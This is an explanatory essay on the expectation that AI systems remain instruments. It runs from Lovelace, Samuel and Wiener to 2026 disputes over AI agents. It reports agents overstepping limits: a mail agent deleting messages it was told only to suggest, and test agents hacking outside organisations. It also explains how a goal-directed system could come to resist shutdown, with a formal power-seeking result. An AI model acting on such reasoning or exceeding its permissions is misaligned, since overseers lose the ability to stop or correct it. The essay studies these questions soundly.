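# The tool assumption: why designers expect powerful machines to stay instruments, and how that expectation has fared

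## What the tool assumption says

The tool assumption is the expectation that something built for human use will stay under human direction and will not threaten its makers. Designers seldom state it, because nobody would think to deny it about most of what they build. The dispute over artificial intelligence has made it explicit. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a version of it on 25 September 2026, after a summer in which AI companies had disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into other organisations' systems. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that he rejected the idea that such programs "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", and said that the companies' own audit trails showed systems carrying out instructions. Townhall's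 *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he also said the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences.

The assumption divides into four claims, and most statements of it contain some mixture of them:

- a machine does only what it was told;
- it has no will of its own;
- it can always be stopped;
- harm comes only from its users.

People combine these claims differently and apply them with very different scope. Ferguson spoke of obedience, will and the blame that falls on the people behind the machine, but he did not say that an agent can always be stopped. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the claims to AI in general. In a 2023 essay quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI will not come to life "any more than your toaster will", and Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes his description of it as "built by people, owned by people,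 used by people, controlled by people". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more guarded before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he called GPT-4, then his company's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said people have a great deal of control over it. He was speaking only of that system, and later in the hearing he acknowledged that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". Christina Montgomery of IBM spoke only of the present when she told the senators that AI systems "are within our control today". By 2026 some executives were treating control as something engineers still had to build. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for systems with "actions we can always contain", as quoted in Business Today's *Microsoft President calls for greater safety oversight*.

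Any of the four claims can be true while another is false. A computer commanded to erase the wrong disk does exactly what it was told, but it may finish before anyone can interrupt it. A well-trained sheepdog has wants of its own, yet it lies down when its handler whistles. A jammed printer ignores every command, but it will hurt nobody unless a person mishandles it. A coal fire heats the room as intended, wants nothing and can be put out with a bucket of water, but in a city of such fires the smoke kills people who only meant to keep warm.

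With AI agents, the claims about obedience and will are the easiest to confuse. Bernard Montel, an executive at the security firm Tenable, argued in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that these models "do not possess agency, malice or free will". In the same answer, he said that a misbehaving agent has usually found a shortcut its developers "failed to anticipate". He therefore accepts that a machine without a will can do things nobody had in mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had pointed out this gap between instruction and intention in a 1960 article. Montel's firm sells protection against such failures, but that does not affect the logic. Even if a program has no desires, its owner may be unable to switch it off in time.

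### Tools, agents and autonomy

A tool is something that has effects only when a person applies it, step by step, for their own purpose. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, adjusting to what it observes. Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions.

Plenty of machines are neither tools nor agents. Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, defines a tool as an object that an actor uses for a purpose, that extends what the actor can do, and with which the actor performs some organised action to change something else. A dish sponge is a tool by this definition. A dishwasher isn't, because the maker has organised the washing in advance and the owner only loads the racks, so Dron calls it an appliance. It runs autonomously for an hour or so but makes no choices. He doesn't consider a sheepdog a tool either; the shepherd's tools are the commands and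 the treats. He puts chatbots nearer the dog than the dishwasher, because no human designed the particular work they do. Unlike dogs, chatbots use tools themselves, and he thinks they act on their users' intentions and have none of their own.

The word "agent" is less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers have used it in different ways since it entered computer science in the 1970s, and that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own process and use of software. Both fit the definition above. So does one that Holden Karnofsky, an early critic of AI-risk arguments, proposed for AI and that Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes. In it, a tool works out the best action and reports it, while an agent also carries it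 out. Popular usage adds a persona. Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School, in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), described a continuum from autocorrect to a "full-fledged agent" with a name and a personality. Neither is necessary, since a nameless program that reorganises a company's files overnight, working out for itself what to move, is an agent. A persona is not enough either, since a charming chatbot that only answers questions is hardly an agent.

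Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation now used for cars. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the system's capability. Even a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal of autonomy if it runs unattended all day. On this view, a developer could in principle limit a very capable agent's autonomy, and keep it close to a tool, by requiring it to consult its user before every action.

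Today's chatbots and AI agents are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the network by giving it a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusting the values slightly to make that continuation more likely. After training on enough text, the network can answer questions and write working code, though no programmer wrote rules for either. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model as more text to continue from.

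In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn reward. A developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The developer specifies only the reward, so training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including methods the developer never thought of and would have forbidden.

### A mail assistant, step by step

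Suppose a supplier emails a purchasing manager to ask whether a delivery can slip by two weeks. The simplest mail assistant offers three short replies: "yes", "no" and "let me check". The manager taps one and presses send. The assistant sends only what she chooses, and closing the window stops it. All four claims easily hold here, although even these short replies came from training rather than a programmer's list.

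Now the assistant drafts the whole reply. She asks it to agree politely, and it does, but it also waives the late fee, which nobody told it to do. If she misses that sentence and sends the message, her company loses money even though no one misused anything. This makes it harder to defend the claims that a machine does only what it was told and that harm comes only from its users, even though the assistant still cannot act. A defender can reply that she read the draft and sent it, so the mistake is hers. That is fair for one letter, but less so when she handles a hundred a day.

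At the next step the assistant sends each message itself once she approves it. Engineers call this arrangement, in which a person must approve each action before it takes effect, a human in the loop. She can still stop the assistant, but doing so now depends on her attention, and she can't take back a message once it is sent. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents whose users mainly approve actions. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* gives an example that is more telling because the article defends supervision, arguing that the methods people use to oversee employees will mostly work on agents too. Its writer was testing Claude Code, a programming agent that asked permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often did not understand what he was approving, grew tired of the questions,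 and gave blanket permission for many common commands.

Finally the manager gives the assistant full access to her inbox and the goal of keeping deliveries on schedule and the inbox empty. It reads what arrives, writes to other suppliers, cancels an order, archives a complaint, and changes course when someone objects. It is only now an agent in the full sense, because it chooses the steps towards the goal she set. This is also the first case that strains the claim that it has no will of its own. It may well want nothing, but it keeps working towards an outcome and finds a way around obstacles, and anyone dealing with it has to plan for that as they would with a determined person. It is also harder to stop, since she has to notice the trouble before she can step in. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' levels, the user can watch a log of activity but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

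In a real case from February 2026, an AI agent failed in a way that this progression would not predict. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so (TechBriefly, 2026). It worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages by TechBriefly's count. She wrote in a post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

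The story rests on Yue's own account, and the damage was modest. Still, she had asked the agent only to make suggestions, and it acted anyway. Her limit was a sentence in its instructions, and the software evidently could delete mail all along. Feng and colleagues are right that a developer can choose how much autonomy to allow, but that choice limits the agent only if something other than the agent's own compliance enforces it. Yue did eventually reach the machine and stop it, so the claim that it can always be stopped held in a weak sense, but by then the agent had already deleted some of her mail.

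### Three ways a creation can harm its makers

A creation can cause harm in three ways. A person can misuse it, its normal use can have side effects that the designer neither intended nor measured, or it can take an action of its own that nobody ordered. A remedy for one kind of harm may not help with the others. For example, locking up a hammer keeps it from a burglar but doesn't protect the carpenter's hearing.

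The tool assumption handles misuse best, as in one hacking case where the intention was entirely human. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that hackers, very likely working for a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

The purest cases of side effects involve no bad intention. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes a dispute in which Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question, and the airline had wanted it answered normally. The airline refused the refund, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible. The tribunal rejected the airline's defence, which in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it remarkable.

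Only the third kind of harm, action that nobody ordered, requires an agent. A hammer can be a weapon and a coal fire can foul the air, but neither can pursue a goal. A boiler that bursts also does something nobody ordered, but it is failing, not using the explosion as a means to an end. This is why Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, thinks the trouble starts when tools become agents. In Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he contrasts a tool under a person's direction with an agent that has access to a computer, email and financial accounts. Sorting harms by human intention hides the distinction between tools and agents. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) separates systems built to do harm, which it likens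 to weapons, from general-purpose ones, which it likens to a hammer that someone may swing in malice or carelessness. Under that scheme, a step the system chose for itself would have to be classed as an accident.

It is also where Ferguson and the companies disagree. The Korea Times reports that three Anthropic models hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and that an OpenAI system got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI described the systems as acting on their own, while Ferguson sees them as tools that followed instructions. The two sides could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about whether an order to reach a goal is also an order to take each step the system finds on the way. Ferguson's conclusion about liability does not depend on the answer, since the law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite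 even if he did not tell the dog to bite.

The hammer comparison rests on an old philosophical view that technology is a neutral means and takes its moral character from the ends people put it to. The best-known critics of this view wrote about whole societies, and their arguments did not depend on machines that act. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Martin Heidegger accepted the definition of technology as a means as correct but thought it missed what matters most. He argued that modern technology leads people to see rivers, forests and finally one another as stock to be drawn on, and that it has most power over those who think it neutral. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published the same year, that efficient methods spread on their own, because whoever declines a more efficient method loses to someone who adopts it. Both arguments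 are so sweeping that it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined a specific case in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The harvester picked tomatoes as its designers intended, and the farmers who bought it used it properly.

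## The claim that a machine does only what it was told

The claim that a machine does only what it was told is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace made it in 1843, in notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was enthusiastic about the machine, and the same notes include a step-by-step plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, an important sequence in mathematics, and suggest that such an engine might one day compose elaborate music. But in this passage she wanted to guard readers against exaggerated ideas of what it could achieve. Later writers used her remark as a reassurance about how machines would behave, although it was about the limits of what the engine could do.

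Alan Turing, a British mathematician and pioneer of computer science, answered Ada Lovelace's objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). To the version that says a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. A critic could say that such surprises reflect only on Turing. His better argument was that people wrongly assume that a mind which grasps a fact also grasps all its consequences at once. For example, nobody who has learned the rules of chess knows from them whether White can force a win.

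Turing also proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. Someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He therefore found it strange to say, as Lovelace had, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing had little to show for his work on learning machines in 1950, but within a decade an engineer at IBM had written a checkers program that learned to play better than its author.

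### Samuel's checkers program

The engineer was Arthur Samuel, and the game was checkers. No computer could search the game to its end. Burck (1964), in the Fortune feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the possible choices in a single game at 10⁴⁰. So Samuel's program looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was for it. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose its best move on each of its turns and that its opponent would choose the move worst for it.

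The estimate was a weighted sum. Samuel drew up a list of features that might matter, such as how freely the pieces could move, how far they had advanced and which side controlled the centre. The list had 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time:

score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the value of any lead in pieces, each f measures one feature of the position, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. A weight is positive if the feature seems to help and negative if it seems to hurt. Samuel set the value of a lead in pieces himself, which tied the program to something that mattered for winning, and let the program find the other weights.

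It found them by checking its estimates against its own look-ahead. Suppose the formula gives the current position 12 points but gives the positions a few moves later only 6. The later figure is usually more trustworthy, because a threat that was hidden at first may by then have led to the loss of a piece. The program therefore treated 12 as too high. It recorded which features tended to look favourable when its estimates were too high and lowered their weights, and it raised the weights of features that looked favourable when its estimates were too low. Features that bore little relation to these corrections went back on the reserve list, and others took their place.

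*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program learned to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of play. For part of this training, the program played against itself instead of a human. One copy adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the learning copy won, the fixed copy took on the winner's weights and they played again. If the learning copy kept losing, the procedure made an arbitrary change to its weights, in case it had settled on a poor formula that small adjustments could not improve. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable", and it remained weak in openings and endings. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reported that a much improved version still could not outplay masters.

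In one sense, Samuel's program produced only what he had put into it. He supplied the rules of the game, the list of features, the look-ahead and the procedure for changing the weights. Every weight followed by arithmetic from these and the games the program played, so a clerk with enough paper and time could have calculated the same moves by hand.

But Samuel did not know what those moves would be. His paper describes the features as ones "whose correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified". He had not told the program how much a feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have. Those facts were implicit in the rules of checkers, and the program learned them by playing. If Samuel could have foreseen each of its moves, he could have played them himself and would not have lost.

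The claim can mean that everything a machine does follows from what people put into it, which is true of Samuel's program. It can also mean that a machine does only what its maker foresaw, and Samuel's program is a counterexample to that. Only the second meaning would give anyone much reason to feel safe, because a maker who had foreseen everything the machine would do could remove whatever was dangerous before switching it on.

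### Wiener's objection

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected two beliefs about machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The first, which he attributed to "the man in the street", was that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. From this, he wrote, people conclude that a man-made machine must remain subject to man, so that someone can always interfere and change its course. As evidence against both beliefs, he cited checkers programs, which he argued showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

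Wiener also wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. That goes too far, because Samuel could stop a game, inspect the weights or erase them. He could lose to his program at checkers and still control it, and he need not keep losing. In a 1964 U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself said that the program beat its inventor systematically only "until he learned a little more about checkers".

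His argument about time is much stronger. Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but doubted they would do so before it had finished acting. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall even though the brakes work. An off-switch is not enough if the person beside it does not know that anything is wrong. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but no longer send back signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

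The owner ordered every one of those bottles, so the factory did only what it was told, and he is still ruined. The factory isn't especially fast, either. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but he wasn't watching what mattered. A faster factory would only give him less time to notice, as has since happened in automated trading, where losses built up in minutes.

Wiener's other argument, drawn from slavery, was that a machine cannot be both fully intelligent and fully subservient. A master wants a slave who is clever enough to help him but also completely obedient. Wiener supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

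The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the philosopher, unlike Samuel's program, had interests of his own. But part of the argument applies even to a machine without interests. The purchasing manager who dictates every word of a letter gets little use out of a clever mail assistant. If she gives it only a goal, it has to make choices that her order did not settle. The more she relies on its judgement, the more of those choices it makes and the less control she has, even if it never wants anything.

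Those choices become dangerous when the goal a designer writes down differs from what the designer wants. Wiener expected governments to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train the machines on war games because they could not train them on real nuclear wars. He warned that if the rules for scoring those games did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. In the 1964 interview he compared the computer to magic, which may give people what they ask for but leaves them to work out what to ask for.

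Samuel's checkers program shows that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee, but it cannot settle this part of the dispute because it could not have done anything he would have hated. He wanted it to win, every surprising move was legal, and the worst that could happen was a lost game.

### Samuel's reply

Newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had imagined machines taking over from people, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Arthur Samuel replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He maintained that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the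 programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

Subsidiary intentions are Samuel's best answer to the argument from surprise. He had not thought of a particular move, but he had asked for a program that won, and the move served that purpose by a method he had written. On this view, an order to win covers every move that helps, which would also put Samuel on Andrew Ferguson's side in the 2026 dispute with the AI companies.

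That is a good reason to hold people responsible for their machines. It is less useful for predicting what a machine will do, since making the surplus bottles is a subsidiary intention too. The remark about the genie has a similar problem. Wiener brought up genies and enchanted brooms because they follow orders literally. He feared a machine that would faithfully carry out a bad order, and Samuel's insistence that machines do as they are told does not address that fear.

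Samuel also told Burck in 1964 that the program beat him without any information or technique that a person could not have. It won, he said, because it had an infallible memory, great accuracy and enough speed to complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This takes the mystery out of the program's victories, and Samuel was right to insist on it. But it does not relieve Wiener's worry about time, because a person who needs years to follow what the machine did in seconds will understand the action only after it has been taken.

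Samuel's other argument was that people would stay in control because they would always have to understand more than the machines they instructed. He accepted that programs would one day modify their own rules, write other programs and even design more powerful machines, but he insisted that people would first have to show them how, which would require a higher order of understanding than the machine's own. His own work only partly fits this argument. He did understand how to make a program learn, which few people did at the time, but he did not have to understand checkers as well as the program eventually played it. The practical appeal of learning was that it let a programmer get results he could not have specified.

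Other critics in 1964 also assumed that computers do only what people have told them to do, but saw that as the danger. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that a human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected situations, while a computer can deal only with the situation its programmer anticipated. He thought this limitation did little harm in technical work, where success is easy to define, but a great deal in business, military or moral decisions, where it isn't. Samuel agreed that computers do only what they are told, but drew the opposite conclusion about how far to trust them.

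Robert Fano, who directed an MIT project to build a computer that more than a hundred people could use at once, offered a simpler defence. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether to halt computer technology before it was too late, he answered that nobody could, any more than they could keep a river from the sea, and that the sensible course was to build dams. A computer in irresponsible hands might be a dangerous weapon, he said, but so might a knife, and nobody would ban knives because people can kill with them. The knife comparison suited a machine that did calculations for people at terminals, but it does not fit Wiener's war game, where the harm comes from the scoring rules even if everyone involved is responsible and means well.

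Wiener still thought the danger was real, but by then he was describing it in terms Samuel could almost have accepted. In the same issue of the magazine, he blamed intellectual laziness and the "worship of gadgetry". He said it would be suicide, not assassination, if people left their decisions to machines and disaster followed.

Samuel returned to the argument in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death. Pesi Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, had asked him to comment on an early paper in which Wiener was more relaxed about automation. Wiener had written in the early 1950s that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) called that conclusion still valid. He thought Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the subject, and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see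 that his fears were "largely unjustified".

The record up to 1981 favours Samuel, but mainly on machines that follow written instructions. Businesses and governments had run computers for a generation, and no machine had done anything like what Wiener feared. But nearly all of those computers ran programs that people had written out in full, and very few learned anything, so they were poor evidence about the learning machines that had worried Wiener. Samuel himself seems to have felt that the technology was moving towards what Wiener feared. In another draft of his comments, he noted that computers were about to enter many fields Wiener had thought closed to them, and that this would have greatly increased Wiener's fears.

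### Why builders find the claim natural

Programmers see the claim confirmed throughout their working lives. Programs constantly do things their programmers did not expect, but a search of the code nearly always turns up an instruction, usually the programmer's own, that explains the trouble. After some years of this, "it did what I told it" seems like plain observation. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes the idea further, arguing that a computer is valuable because it cannot think, since it preserves human thoughts in a form it can execute. That describes a payroll program very well, but it fits less naturally with the weights in Samuel's program, which recorded facts about checkers that no human had yet thought of.

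Builders also dislike hearing people talk about machines as if they were persons. Burck noted in 1964 that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because its human overtones provoked emotional responses unrelated to the work. Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, thought that hostility to the question of whether machines can think was discouraging research on it. In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", a paper from the early 1960s, he asked sceptics only to tolerate colleagues who wanted to investigate the question, not to change their own answer. Saying "It only does what it's told" is a convenient way to end that discussion. Because the phrase corrects a real mistake about machines, people who say it can easily feel that they have dealt with the risk as well.

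*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, and describes widespread fear for jobs and of creations that might turn on their creators. IBM stood to gain from showing off a clever machine, but the machine might also frighten customers. Before the company demonstrated Samuel's first checkers program, its president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., predicted that the event would raise the share price by 15 points, and the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* records that it did. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of artificial intelligence, IBM ended its research programme in the field around 1960, after shareholders questioned the expense and its marketing staff noticed customers' alarm, and began spreading the message that computers can only do what they are told.

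None of this makes the claim false, and it would be unfair to treat Samuel as a spokesman for IBM. He held the same view in 1981, long after he had left the company for Stanford University and was no longer in the business of selling computers.

Sam Altman had several of these motives when he described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" at the Senate hearing in May 2023. The transcript, published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, shows that he was answering a question about fear. Senator Richard Blumenthal had read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then said that his own worst nightmare was the loss of jobs, and asked Altman for his. Altman replied about jobs, saying that people easily confuse a tool with a creature and that GPT-4 was good at doing tasks, not whole jobs. He said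 that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world only after Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

He also agreed that powerful new systems should face scrutiny like that for nuclear reactors, GeekWire reported, so he wasn't using the phrase to avoid regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM drew a more convenient conclusion from the same idea. She told the senators that AI was "just a tool" and that tools can serve different purposes, so Congress should regulate particular uses and not the technology itself. Her argument is weaker if some of the harm comes from what the developer has built and not only from how it is used.

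### When developers train behaviour instead of writing it

Samuel told Burck of one apparent exception to his argument. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Researchers were already making devices whose connections grew stronger with success. One of them, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, improved with practice at recognising letters and numbers. But Samuel thought a reasonable copy of a brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection. At those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each come to only about 10 billion dollars.

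Samuel also believed that such machines would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that human control would grow with that understanding. The first belief has turned out wrong. The neural networks behind today's language models descend from devices like the Perceptron, though they are not copies of a brain, and developers made them far more capable without a matching advance in understanding what goes on inside them. Marcus told the senators in 2023 that even the makers of these systems "don't entirely understand how they work".

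A language model differs from Samuel's program largely in how much of it a person can read. Samuel chose his features, so every weight had a meaning he could state. If the program put too much value on holding the centre, he could see that in the number. The developers of a language model choose the network's structure, the text and the rewards, but training sets billions of values that have no such labels. The model's output still results entirely from what went in, but that includes far more text than anyone at the company has read, and rewards for behaviour that nobody planned. When the model does something unwelcome, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. The developers can train it further and test whether the behaviour has gone, or use ordinary software to restrict the model.

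Training also changes what it means to tell a machine something. In Samuel's program, the rule that an ordinary piece may not move backwards was part of the code, so the program could not learn to break it. An instruction to a language model is only more text, and developers have to test how reliably the model follows it. Summer Yue's mail agent, for example, did not follow the instruction she gave it.

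## The claim that machines have no will of their own

A machine can ignore an instruction without wanting anything. Summer Yue's mail agent deleted her messages, but nobody supposes that it meant to harm her. For this reason, many people who accept that machines will blunder in ways their makers did not foresee still believe that machines will never try to gain an advantage over anyone.

### The argument from evolution

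The best case for this view rests on the origin of human ambition. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long argued that people who fear clever machines confuse intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, with motivation, which supplies the end. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, extended the argument in a 2019 Scientific American article. They argued that humans compete for survival and status because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and that a computer program, which has no such ancestry, would want to dominate only if an engineer gave it that desire.

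Much of the claim that machines have no will of their own is right. A wish for rank does not require much intelligence, since even hens compete for it, and great skill can exist without such a wish. Chess programs, for example, have been better than any human for about two decades, and none has tried to enter more tournaments.

The argument is weaker for language models, because they learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. That text is full of ambition, rivalry and fear of death, and a model trained to continue it can produce similar behaviour whether or not it feels anything. But the same model can write both tyrants and nurses convincingly, so its training text alone is not enough to predict which it will behave like.

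### A dispute over the word "agent"

In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and must monitor and reflect on its own conduct, and that current machines cannot do these things. She considers calling AI an agent an increasingly common mistake, and quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as an example. Harari said on The Daily Show that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and that it is the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

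Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, also thinks this kind of talk hides the people who design and control machines. If the public comes to see a machine as making the decisions, those people gain power without attracting much notice. She makes a similar complaint about describing AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners who can both bear moral responsibility.

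Harari and Margaryan mean different things by "agent". A program that works out for itself which files to move is an agent by Harari's standard but far from one by Margaryan's, so both could be right about it. Some philosophers would reject even her claim that current machines lack intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in work cited by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argue that today's language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions.

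Margaryan is right about responsibility, as Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot shows. But a company that accepts full responsibility for a program still has to work out what the program will do. Her view of AI as a tool is also partly a proposal. She says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, which is no assurance that it will.

In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is fairer to the tool view than most of its opponents are. She reminds people who reject it that it describes almost every AI system in use and most other technology. She doubts that it will continue to fit AI, partly because developers train AI systems instead of assembling them from parts they understand, and partly because some systems have begun to notice when they are being tested, whereas a phone does not behave differently because someone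 is testing its water resistance.

Toner also suggests a middle position, thinking of advanced AI as an optimisation process, like a market or a bureaucracy. Nobody thinks a market has a mind, but people can't put one down like a hammer, and it makes sense to ask what it is optimising for. We can answer that question about a machine without deciding whether it has a will.

### Goals that help with other goals

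The main reply to the evolution argument is that even a machine with no wish for power could have reason to keep itself running. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that this would be true of a system pursuing almost any goal, because it could not finish the job if it were turned off. Staying on would be an instrumental goal, one sought because it helps with many other goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

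The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He started from almost the same idea as Pinker, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate, while Bostrom concluded that intelligence does not guarantee decent goals either. He then argued that machines with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones: to survive, to keep their goals from being changed, to think better, and to acquire technology and resources.

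Arthur Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", which a machine derives from its programmer's intentions, are much the same idea as the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom later described. Samuel found the idea reassuring, but Omohundro and Bostrom worried that an innocent request could lead a machine to protect itself without being asked to.

Suppose the purchasing manager's mail assistant has the goal of keeping deliveries on schedule, and she plans to switch it off at noon. If the assistant can predict that this would delay some afternoon deliveries, it will rank plans in which it keeps running above plans in which it doesn't. It can do this without fear, but it must pursue a goal over time, take its own shutdown into account and be able to affect it. Most software does none of these things, so people don't worry that a spreadsheet will resist being shut down. Researchers ran a number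 of experiments in 2025 and 2026 to test whether real AI agents resist shutdown.

### Counting the outcomes

A small example shows how a preference for staying on can arise from arithmetic. A system can shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and then choose between two others. It picks the outcome with the highest reward. If nobody knows how the rewards are arranged, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have the highest, so shutting down is best in 1 case out of 3 and staying on in the other 2.

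If staying on can lead to n outcomes and shutting down to only one, staying on is best in n cases out of n + 1. That is 9 in 10 for nine outcomes and 99 in 100 for ninety-nine. Staying on gives the system more chances of finding the best reward, even though it gets no bonus for being on. This result requires the system to look ahead, because one that cared only about the next moment would gain nothing from choices it could make later.

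*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proved general results of this kind. It used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on its state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

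They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a long-run total into something like an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same random reward for ever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the better of two random rewards, so its power is 2/3. (This is an amount of reward, and its match with the 2 cases in 3 above does not mean that the two figures measure the same thing.)

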